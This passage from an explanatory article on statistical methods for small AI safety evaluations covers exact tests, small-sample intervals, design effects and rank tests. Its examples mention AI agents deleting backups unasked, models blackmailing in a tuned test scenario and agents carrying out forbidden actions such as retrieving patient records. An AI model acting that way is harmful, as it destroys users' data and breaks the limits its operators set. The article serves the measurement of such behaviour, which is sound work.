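The newer version may still be better. AISI called its results stronger partly because it also solved a second simulated attack, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. One genuine completion is enough to show that a model can do something at all, but showing that its success rate has risen takes many more attempts or a finer measure. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each attempt completes, and the earlier version averaged 22. These counts distinguish a near miss from an early failure, so they can reveal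 an improvement that the number of completions would not.

### Why Fisher's test is conservative

A conservative test produces fewer false positives than its alpha allows, but it also has less power to detect a real difference. With ten trials per condition and an alpha of 0.05, Fisher's test gives a false positive at most 1.3% of the time.

Fisher's test is conservative because only a small number of results are possible. It takes the total number of unsafe trials as given and considers how they could be split between the conditions. If the total is four, the most extreme split gives p = 0.087, so no study with four unsafe trials can be significant. If the total is five, only a 5–0 split is significant, and it occurs by chance 3.3% of the time. No total brings the false-positive rate up to the full 5%. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* likewise attributes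 the conservatism mainly to this discreteness, which affects tests that fix the total much more than tests that don't. In the simulations in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, 10,000 comparisons of two groups of ten, with a true rate of 50% in each, produced only a handful of different p-values.

In the invented study, the team fixes the number of trials in each condition but not the total number of unsafe actions. Barnard's test assumes this design. It adds up the probabilities of all possible pairs of unsafe-action counts that are at least as extreme as the observed pair, where "extreme" might mean a large difference relative to its standard error. These probabilities depend on the unsafe rate that the two conditions would share under the null hypothesis. That rate is unknown, so the test calculates a p-value for every rate from 0% to 100% and uses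 the largest.

For 4 unsafe trials against 0, the largest value is 0.042, at a shared rate of 50%. The difference is therefore significant, although it was not under Fisher's test.

Boschloo's test works the same way but uses Fisher's p-value to decide which pairs of counts are more extreme. In this example it also gives 0.042. It never has less power than Fisher's test, and it keeps the false-positive rate at or below alpha. The gain can be large in small studies. With ten trials per condition, 4 against 0 is now significant, which raises the chance of detecting the complete removal of a 50% behaviour from 62% to 83%. But for AISI's 3 against 6, Boschloo's test gives p = 0.26, so no reasonable choice of test would make that comparison significant.

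Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether to treat the total number of events as fixed. Fay and Hunsberger summarise Frank Yates's defence of doing so. He argued that the total carries almost no information about the difference between the groups, so an analyst loses little by fixing it. He also thought that the other tests' greater power mattered only to people who rely too much on a fixed significance threshold, and that researchers should report the p-value itself. Most discussants of his paper agreed, including Barnard, who had invented the rival approach.

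Yates's advice suits a researcher who is adding one piece of evidence to many. It suits the firm less well, because the firm must decide whether to install the monitor and has already set the result that would persuade it. Power matters for that kind of decision, so Boschloo's test is the better default. The team has to choose the test before seeing the data, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would lower the reported value from 0.087 to 0.042 without any new evidence.

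Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test for speed and a close relative of Boschloo's test for power. Where a strict guarantee on the false-positive rate isn't vital, they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 4 against 0, this gives a p-value of 0.043, very close to Boschloo's. The mid-p test's false-positive rate can exceed alpha, but in one set of 3,125 situations that they cite, the rate at the 5% level typically stayed within 5% in 90% to 95% of them.

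Power alone is a poor reason to prefer a test. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* compared several tests on small tables and found Fisher's the least powerful, followed by Barnard's, and the approximate likelihood-ratio test the most powerful. But with ten trials per condition, the likelihood-ratio test would treat three unsafe results against none as significant (p = 0.03). If both conditions had a true unsafe rate of 20%, about 7% of studies would by chance have no unsafe results in one condition and at least three in the other. Some of the test's extra power therefore comes from a false-positive rate above the nominal 5%.

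### Better intervals for small samples

The normal approximation also causes problems after the study, when researchers put error bars on their results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how serious these problems are. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating an average as approximately normal when the sample is large.

They simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in all. They then calculated several kinds of interval for each dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. That share is the coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

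With 100 items, the normal-approximation interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data thousands of times, also covered the true rate too rarely.

The normal interval fails most obviously when a model misbehaves in 0% or 100% of trials. Its standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so in both cases the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. A team that saw no deletions in ten trials would report a rate of 0% ± 0%. This problem matters more for safety than for exam scores, because a good safeguard pushes the rate towards zero. If the true unsafe rate is 2% and the team runs 50 trials, there will be no unsafe actions in 36% of studies. The interval excludes the true rate in all of those studies, so its coverage cannot exceed 64%.

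The Wilson interval repairs this with little extra work. It includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, calculating the standard error from the candidate rather than from the observation. For x unsafe actions in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²).

For 0 unsafe actions in 10 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. For the instruction's 8 in 50, it runs from 8% to 29%, compared with 6% to 26% for the normal interval. A related method combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference between two rates. For AISI's counts, that interval runs from a fall of 12 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 60.

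A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before any data are collected. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After x unsafe actions in n trials, the updated distribution of plausible rates is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and its middle 95% is the interval. For 0 in 10, the interval runs from about 0.2% to 28%, similar to Wilson's. In the simulations, both kinds of interval came close to their stated coverage even with few items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single rate and the Bayesian method for comparing two. For comparisons, they found that intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide and normal intervals were too narrow.

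The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other, which a p-value does not. For AISI's 3 and 6 completions, flat priors put the probability that the newer version has the higher success rate at 90%. This is easier to act on than p = 0.37 and doesn't conflict with it. But the 90% depends on the prior, and a flat prior assumes that the two rates are not exactly equal. That is a generous assumption for safety interventions, many of which may have no effect.

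### When the normal approximation is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues warn in their title against using the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, but they deliberately avoid naming a cutoff because it depends on the context. They accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and work equally well in large samples and much better in small ones, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough.

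That argument is a good one for analysing results but is weaker for planning. Fay and Hunsberger think approximations are often unnecessary now that computers are fast, but still see a use for them in deriving simple sample-size formulas. A plan depends on guesses about p₁ and p₂, and errors in those guesses usually matter far more than errors from the approximation. If a team plans for a halving from 50% and the control's rate turns out to be 40%, it needs 79 trials instead of 55, whereas allowing for Fisher's test would have added only 8.

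A sensible approach is therefore to use the formula for a first estimate, then calculate the chosen design's power under the planned test. With two counts of at most 50, a computer can do this exactly in well under a second by listing every possible result and adding up the probabilities of the significant ones. For the analysis, an exact test and a Wilson or Bayesian interval take no extra effort.

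### When nothing happens

Teams often hope to see no unsafe actions at all, and then have to decide what that proves. If the true unsafe rate is r, the probability of n safe trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | One-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate |
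|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 30 | 10% |
| 0 of 50 | 6% |
| 0 of 100 | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1% |

These bounds are one-sided because, after a count of zero, the only uncertainty is how high the rate might be. For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ n gives nearly the same bound.

An agent that would delete the backup one time in four could pass ten trials without an incident. The 2026 forum post on blackmail found a rate of 0% in 100 runs for some recent models, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3% in that scenario. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every unsafe action. If it catches only 90% of them, finding none in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.5% rather than 5.8%.

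The firm will let the agent work unsupervised only if the deletion rate is at most 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs 299 trials without a deletion. If one deletion occurs, it needs about 473 trials in total, so a team that expects an occasional failure should plan for that many from the start. Fifty trials without a deletion could not rule out rates up to almost 6%. At that upper rate, a disk that fills up 40 times a year would mean two or three lost backups a year.

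## When do repeated trials count as separate evidence?

The sample-size formula assumes that trials are independent. In the invented study, the runs are independent only as samples of the agent's behaviour on this one file server. Fifty runs therefore give a fair estimate of how often the agent deletes that folder. The firm can learn little from them about what the agent would do with duplicate customer records or old email accounts, because all fifty runs share the same message, folder names and tempting shortcut. If the word "backup" is unusually easy to miss on this server, for example, that affects every run.

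The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one separate observation. This is the trial when the claim is about this server, but the scenario when the claim is about careless deletion in general. The invented study has only one scenario, so it has only one observation for the general claim.

### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

Suppose the team writes four more scenarios in which tidying up tempts the agent to destroy something, and runs each one 20 times under the control and 20 times with the instruction.

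| Scenario | Unsafe, control | Unsafe, instruction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk on the file server | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 25 points |
| Duplicate customer records | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 points |
| Old email accounts | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 points |
| Unused cloud machines | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 35 points |
| Cluttered code repository | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 45 points |
| All five | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 24 points |

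The overall rates are still 40% and 16%, but the control's rate ranges from 5% to 75% across scenarios. The precision of the 40% estimate depends on what the team wants it to describe.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of the same kind "generalized accuracy".

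If the 40% describes only these five scenarios, the uncertainty comes only from chance variation between runs. The standard error is about 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 32% to 48%. If the 40% describes similar scenarios in general, the five are a sample, and the standard error is the standard deviation of their rates divided by √5, or 28.5 ÷ 2.24 = 12.7 points. The multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval runs from 5% to 75%.

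Treating all 100 trials as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which is slightly too large for a claim about these specific questions and far too small for a claim about questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, shows the same gap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on similar ones.

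The narrow claim is enough for a firm whose agent will only ever clear this one disk, but a developer who says the instruction makes agents safer is making the broad claim. For that claim, even the wide interval may understate the uncertainty, because it assumes the scenarios are a random sample of such situations. Miller states this assumption explicitly, imagining that an evaluation's questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Researchers rarely sample safety scenarios this way. Anthropic, for example, revised its blackmail scenario until models misbehaved in it. At best, the interval for a set of hand-tuned scenarios applies to other scenarios the same team would have produced by the same method.

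### The design effect

The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike two trials are because they share a scenario. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. With k scenarios and m trials of each, the variance of the overall average is

variance = (between-scenario variance ÷ k) + (within-scenario variance ÷ km).

Writing the two variances as ρ and 1 − ρ times the total gives

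variance = (total variance ÷ km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that km independent trials would have, and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. When ρ is 0, the scenarios all have the same rate and every trial counts as separate evidence. Twenty trials of a scenario give no more information than one when ρ is 1, because they all end the same way.

For 5 scenarios with 20 trials each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 100 trials therefore give about as much information as 100 ÷ 6.7, or about 15, independent trials. A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for scenarios as varied as those in the table, whose counts give an estimate of 0.28. If unsafe rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ρ would be one third.

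| How 100 trials are spread (ρ = 0.3) | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios × 1 trial | 1.0 | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 20 × 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 10 × 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 5 × 20 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 1 × 100 | 30.7 | 3 |

Running more trials of the same five scenarios adds little. Increasing the trials of each from 20 to 200 raises the equivalent number from 15 to 16.5, and it can never exceed k ÷ ρ, which is 16.7 here. The last row is the invented study's own design, which has only one scenario. A team that uses it cannot estimate ρ, because that requires comparing results across scenarios.

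### When both conditions use the same scenarios

These figures are for a single rate. Variation between scenarios adds less uncertainty to a comparison if both conditions use the same scenarios, because a scenario that provokes deletion tends to do so in both, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. The remaining variation is in the intervention's effect from one scenario to the next.

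In the table, the drops range from 5 to 45 points, with a standard deviation of 16.7. For scenarios like these, the standard error of the average drop is 16.7 ÷ √5 = 7.5 points. If the team had used five scenarios for the control and five different ones for the instruction, with the same spread of rates, the standard error would have been 13.8 points.

| Standard error of the 24-point drop | Points |
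|---|---|
| For these five scenarios only | 5.5 |
| Treating all 200 trials as independent | 6.1 |
| For scenarios like these, both conditions on the same five | 7.5 |
| For scenarios like these, each condition on its own five | 13.8 |

With shared scenarios, treating trials as independent therefore causes a smaller error than the design effect of 6.7 suggests, and the size of the error depends on how much the instruction's effect varies between scenarios. Part of the variation in the observed drops is run-to-run noise. Without that noise, the effect has a standard deviation of about 11 points across scenarios. If the effect were the same in every scenario, every trial would count as separate evidence. If the instruction worked well in some scenarios and backfired in others, giving a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error with five scenarios would be at least 30 ÷ √5 ≈ 13 points,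 however many trials the team ran.

Some variation between scenarios is unavoidable when effects are measured in percentage points, because an instruction cannot lower a 5% unsafe rate by 24 points. The same effect may be fairly steady when expressed as a ratio.

### Miller's formulas

Miller applied this reasoning to language-model evaluation, with questions in place of scenarios. A model's score on a question is its average score on that question plus a random part that varies from answer to answer. The variance of the overall score is therefore the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question, all divided by the number of questions. Collecting K answers to each question divides the within-question part by K but does not change the between-question part.

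Questions can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The standard error then has to include the product of the deviations for every pair of scores in the same group, which is equivalent to adding up the deviations within each group before squaring each group's total. In the five-scenario table, the control's counts differ from their average of 8 by 0, −7, −4, 4 and 7. The squares sum to 130, and √130 ÷ 100 gives a clustered standard error of 11.4 points. This is below the 12.7 found earlier because the basic clustered formula doesn't adjust for the small number of groups.

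On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one (1.34 against 0.44). On MGSM, which includes each mathematics question in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the simple one, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

To compare two models, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences between their scores on each question. This halves the variance when the two models' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, and there is no run-to-run noise. In Miller's worked example, the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9.

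 That reduction corresponds to a correlation of one third, and the 1/9 reappears in the sample-size example below.

The number of questions needed is

n = (z for alpha/2 + z for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference to detect, ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-question variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. In a safety study, A and B are the two conditions, and ω measures how much the intervention's effect varies across scenarios.

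The fall in the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, mentioned earlier, comes from Miller's example of 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9, both within-question variances at 1/6, and 10 answers per question instead of 1. (The formula itself gives 13.3 and 7.6, the figures used in the table.)

| Answers per question | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 |
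| 100 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 6.6 |

A second answer to each question lowers the minimum detectable difference by almost 3 points, while going from 10 answers to 100 lowers it by less than 1. By 100 answers, nearly all the remaining variance is ω² ÷ n, which only new questions can reduce. Asking about 610 questions once each would detect the same 7.6-point difference as asking 198 questions ten times each, with 610 answers per model instead of 1,980.

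Given the variances in the five-scenario table, detecting an average drop of 10 points takes 22 scenarios with 20 trials each, or 440 trials per condition. With 5 trials each, it takes 59 scenarios but only 295 trials per condition. With fewer than 10 scenarios, no number of trials is enough. The better design depends on whether scenarios or trials take more resources, and for long agent tasks both can take a lot.

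### What happens with few sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that makes many variants of each school problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one small model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

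From pilot data on 15 separate questions, Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 and predicted that concentrating the problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. The simple design effect gives only √7.66 = 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template sets used up to three quarters of the available templates at a given difficulty, which made those sets unusually alike. At a ρ this high, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

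A safety team should not reuse the 0.74, because each problem's score was an average of 16 attempts, which removes most of the run-to-run noise and so raises ρ. ρ also depends on the kind of source. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, tasks from the same repository had a ρ of only about 0.04. Even at that low ρ, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

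Methods that estimate between-source variation from the evaluation itself fail when there are few sources. Qiu tested a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates or repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same one. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from other data, gave coverage of 93% to 98%.

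A small behavioural evaluation could also take ρ from earlier studies of similar scenarios, but ρ depends on the model too. Among the coding systems on SWE-bench, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for a pilot, which is more than many small evaluations have in total. The GSM-Symbolic pilot also took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it would save calls overall only if the team reused the estimate.

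### Repeated runs in a comparison of safety prompts

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared three system prompts for an agent: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. They tested six models on requests for forbidden actions, such as retrieving patient records. Each model was given 42 scenarios from six professional domains, with two phrasings of each scenario, making 84 configurations. Each configuration was run three times, for 252 trials.

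The paper reports about 252 pooled trials per model and condition, and a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points. Its results table lists about 756 trials per cell because it also pools three settings of a monitoring system, and the reported p-values are consistent with this larger sample. For Claude, the reported p-value for a fall in the safe rate from 80% to 74% is 0.007, whereas 252 trials per condition would give about 0.11.

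Cartagena and Teixeira found that 16 of their 18 comparisons between prompts remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but they acknowledge that their test ignores the correlation between runs of the same configuration. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 runs per cell, and repeated this 100 times. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons stayed significant, including the neutral prompt against the safety prompt for all six models.

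The check assumes that repeated runs add no information, as if ρ were 1, when in fact they add some. The three comparisons that dropped out had the smallest effects, and the smaller sample alone could explain why they did. But the check is too lenient in another respect, because the 84 configurations still share 42 scenarios and six domains, and results varied by domain. Under the neutral prompt, Claude was safe in 98% of human-resources trials but only 49% of software-operations trials.

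The test also did not account for every prompt being tested on the same scenarios, and this omission can make the standard error too large. Averaging the runs of each scenario and analysing the 42 differences between prompts would have been better, since this uses all the data and accounts for both the repeated runs and the shared scenarios. The main result would probably hold, because the safety prompt raised the safe rate in every model, by between 15 and 42 points.

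### Tests for shared scenarios

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of McNemar's test, which compares two conditions when each scenario gives one yes-or-no result under each. The researchers asked a model to write programs that would undo changes an agent had made to its own software. Of 143 tasks, the model succeeded on 142 with a brief report of what had gone wrong and on 133 with a more detailed one.

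| | Success with detailed report | Failure with detailed report |
|---|---|---|
| Success with brief report | 132 | 10 |
| Failure with brief report | 1 | 0 |

The 132 tasks that succeeded both ways say nothing about which report is better. McNemar's test uses only the 11 discordant pairs, the tasks whose result changed. If the reports were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 is

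p = 2 × (1 + 11) ÷ 2¹¹ = 24 ÷ 2,048 = 0.0117.

A result based on 143 tasks therefore depends on 11 of them. The tasks came from only four families, so even those 11 may not be fully separate evidence. The difference kept the same direction whichever family Sah and colleagues left out. With a second model on 48 tasks, the detailed report did slightly better instead (p = 0.375).

Pairing did not help here, since Fisher's test on the same totals gives p = 0.010. Pairing helps when the same scenarios tend to fail in both conditions. Suppose the firm runs 50 different scenarios once per condition and finds 20 unsafe results in the control and 8 with the instruction. If 7 of those 8 scenarios also failed in the control, the discordant pairs split 13 to 1 and p = 0.002. If only 3 of the 8 also failed in the control, the split is 17 to 5 and p = 0.017. Readers cannot work out the split from the totals,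 so researchers should report the discordant pairs.

McNemar's test does not suit repeated trials of the same scenario, because matching the first control run with the first instruction run would be arbitrary. The team should instead average the trials for each scenario and condition, then test the differences between conditions. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. For the five-scenario table this is 24 ÷ 7.5 = 3.2, which gives p = 0.03.

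The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the t-test's assumption that the differences follow a bell curve with the weaker assumption that they are spread symmetrically around their centre. It ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend. Suppose severity falls in seven of eight scenarios and rises in the other. If the rise is the smallest of the eight changes, the sum is 1. Of the 256 possible patterns of signs, 2 give a sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 2 ÷ 256 = 0.016. If the rise is the largest change, the sum is 8 and p = 0.20.

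With five scenarios, the signed-rank test cannot reach 0.05. Even if all five differences go the same way, as they do in the table, p = 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625. The test needs at least six scenarios, and with six, all the differences must go the same way. The usual version also drops scenarios with no difference, so those in which the agent never misbehaves under either condition don't count towards the six. The t-test's 0.03 depends on an assumption that can't be checked with only five values.

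Paired designs are the norm for language models, and *EvalStats*-style tools reflect this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends no intervals for comparing independent samples, a comparison it describes as uncommon in AI evaluation. The original invented study, with its single scenario, is one of those uncommon cases.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model analyses every trial at once and estimates how much the scenarios differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, a suitable version is

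log-odds of an unsafe action = a + b × intervention + u + v × intervention,

where "intervention" is 1 with the instruction and 0 without it. The average effect is b. Each scenario has its own u, which makes it more or less dangerous than average, and its own v, which makes the instruction more or less effective there. The model estimates the spread of u and v across scenarios. If the team leaves out v, it assumes that the instruction changes the log-odds equally everywhere, and the standard error of b will be too small if that is wrong.

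These statistical models can handle unequal numbers of trials and several interventions together. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simpler methods did. The statistical models can also separate inconsistency in answers to the same question from differences in difficulty between questions. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On the first task, results varied more between questions, so adding questions would help more there. On the second, they varied more between repeated answers to the same question, so adding repeats would help more.

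The added precision depends on further assumptions, including the shape of the distribution of u and v. NIST says no single formula suits every evaluation and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. Its examples are benchmarks with many questions, but with only five scenarios, the software may estimate the spread of v as zero because it has too little data, which has the same effect as leaving v out. A Bayesian version can prevent this by starting from a prior for how much effects usually vary, but the result will then depend heavily on that prior.

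## How does the Mann–Whitney test work, and when does it fit?

Severity scores carry more information than a count of unsafe actions, but they rarely follow a bell curve, and one or two extreme values can dominate their average. The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the scores, so both problems affect it much less. It assumes independent trials in two separate groups, so it does not suit scenarios matched across conditions.

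### The test by hand

Suppose the first five trials in each condition give these severity scores:

- control: 62, 71, 55, 80, 48
- instruction: 30, 41, 22, 58, 15

There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a control trial with an instruction trial. The control scores of 62, 71 and 80 are higher than all five instruction scores. The control scores of 55 and 48 are each higher than four instruction scores and lower than the fifth, 58. The control score is therefore higher in 23 pairs and lower in 2. The test statistic, U, is the smaller of these counts, so U = 2. The probability of superiority is 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92, and Cliff's delta is 0.84.

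Software usually gets the same count from ranks. When all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the control trials have ranks 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which sum to 38. Subtracting 15, the smallest possible sum of five ranks, gives 23.

To calculate the p-value, we assume that the instruction has no effect. The labels "control" and "instruction" are then arbitrary, and any five of the ten scores were equally likely to be the control's. Of the 252 ways to choose five scores from ten, one gives the instruction a count of 0, one gives it 1, and two give it 2. The probability of a result at least this extreme in this direction is 4 ÷ 252 = 0.016, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.032.

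A test that reassigns the observed scores to conditions in this way is called a permutation test, and it works with other statistics too. The average severity is 63.2 in the control and 33.2 with the instruction, a difference of 30 points. Only 3 of the 252 splits put the control average at least 30 points higher, so a two-sided permutation test of the averages gives p = 6 ÷ 252 = 0.024. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread, gives about 0.015, but it assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and five scores per condition are too few to check that.

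With 10 trials per condition there are 184,756 splits, which a computer can list in a moment. With 50 there are about 10²⁹, so software either draws several thousand splits at random or uses a normal approximation.

### The smallest p-value a study can reach

The most extreme result is complete separation, where every control trial scores higher than every intervention trial. Without ties, only one split of the scores is that extreme in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of possible splits.

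| Trials per condition | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |

With three trials per condition, no safeguard could produce a significant result, however well it worked. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* gives the general rule that the p-value always exceeds 0.05 when the two groups have seven or fewer observations in total.

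Five trials per condition can reach significance, but only if at most 2 of the 25 pairs go in the opposite direction to the rest. A third such pair raises the p-value to 0.056. Correcting for several comparisons requires smaller p-values, which raises the minimum number of trials.

### What a significant result means

The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is that the two distributions of scores are identical, including in spread and shape. The calculation depends on this because the condition labels are arbitrary only if the distributions are identical. Researchers usually want the narrower conclusion that one condition has a higher median, a higher average or a general tendency towards higher scores. Each of these conclusions needs further assumptions.

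The Mann–Whitney test can safely be read as a comparison of medians only if the two distributions would be identical whenever their medians were equal. The dental-research guide, like many textbooks, describes it as a comparison of medians. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, simulated a case where that description fails. One population was spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, half the values lay between 0 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1.5. Both medians were 0.5, but with large enough samples the test rejected the null hypothesis almost every time. Comparing medians can also miss a real effect. In the invented study, 60% of control trials and 84% of trials with the instruction are safe. If every safe trial scores 0, both medians are 0, although the instruction clearly reduces severity.

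A significant Mann–Whitney result also doesn't show that two groups have different means or medians. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, drew samples from pairs of skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians but different standard deviations. For one pair, whose standard deviations differed by only 10%, the Mann–Whitney test was significant in 99% of simulated studies with 1,000 observations per group, while Welch's t-test was significant in about 5%. The problem is smaller in small samples, but it remains. Across all the settings that used the same family of distributions, the Mann–Whitney test was significant in 9% of studies with 10 observations per group and 29% of those with 50.

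Fagerland does not count these results as errors, because the true probability of superiority in the first example was 0.56, not 0.5. But they would mislead a reader who took them as evidence about average severity.

The remaining interpretation, that one condition tends to score higher, is the closest to what the test measures. But unequal spread can produce false positives even here. Suppose the plan leaves average severity at 50 but makes the agent erratic, so that the standard deviation rises from 10 to 20. If both distributions are bell curves, the probability of superiority is exactly 0.5. The test nevertheless calculates its standard error as if the spreads were equal, and how much this matters depends on the group sizes:

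- equal groups: about 6% false positives
- twice as many control trials as plan trials: about 9%
- twice as many plan trials as control trials: about 3%

More data does not help, since these are the rates that large samples approach. Karch's simulation of the same two-to-one difference in standard deviation also gave about 9%, up to the largest samples tested. (The paper describes the larger group as the one with the wider spread, but a rate of 9% arises only when the smaller group has it.)

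This matters when several interventions share one control. A team may sensibly give the shared control extra trials, but if an intervention makes the agent less consistent, the smaller group then has the more variable scores, which raises the false-positive rate. Keeping the groups equal limits the increase. In large, equal groups, the rate would reach only about 11% even if one condition's scores were vastly more spread out than the other's.

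### The Brunner–Munzel test

The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the same probability of superiority but does not assume equal distributions. Its null hypothesis is that this probability is 0.5. It modifies the Mann–Whitney test much as Welch's t-test modifies the ordinary t-test, by estimating the noise separately in each group.

In the worked example, the first step is to find the share of instruction trials that each control trial exceeds. In the order listed, these shares are 1, 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.8. The next step is to find the share of control trials that exceed each instruction trial, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0.6 and 1. Both lists average 0.92, the probability of superiority. Their variances are 0.012 and 0.032. With P for the probability of superiority, s² for these variances and n for the group sizes, the test statistic is

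t = (P − 0.5) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = 0.42 ÷ √(0.012/5 + 0.032/5) = 4.5.

The usual version of the test compares this with a t-distribution, here with 6.6 degrees of freedom, and gives a p-value of about 0.003. This is far too low. The Mann–Whitney test would give 0.0079 even for complete separation, and these data are not completely separated.

A permutation version solves this by recalculating t for every split of the ten scores. Of the 252 splits, 4 give a t at least as extreme in the same direction, so the two-sided p is 0.032, the same as for the Mann–Whitney test. Karch recommends the permutation version for groups smaller than ten. For larger groups, the ordinary version's false-positive rate never exceeded 6% in Karch's simulations at an alpha of 0.05, while the Mann–Whitney test's rate reached 10% in some settings even with the largest samples.

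The greater protection comes with little loss of power. When the distributions differed only in location, Brunner–Munzel had up to 4 points more power for symmetric data, while Mann–Whitney had up to 10 points more for skewed data. Karch concludes that Brunner–Munzel should be the default.

That advice needs a qualification for small evaluations with several interventions, because correcting for multiple comparisons lowers alpha. In *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) ran 100,000 simulations per setting with at least 15 observations in each group. They found that the ordinary Brunner–Munzel test gave too many false positives in small samples, and that the excess grew as alpha fell to 0.01 and 0.005. The permutation version was more reliable, but it still gave somewhat too many false positives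 when the smaller group had the wider spread.

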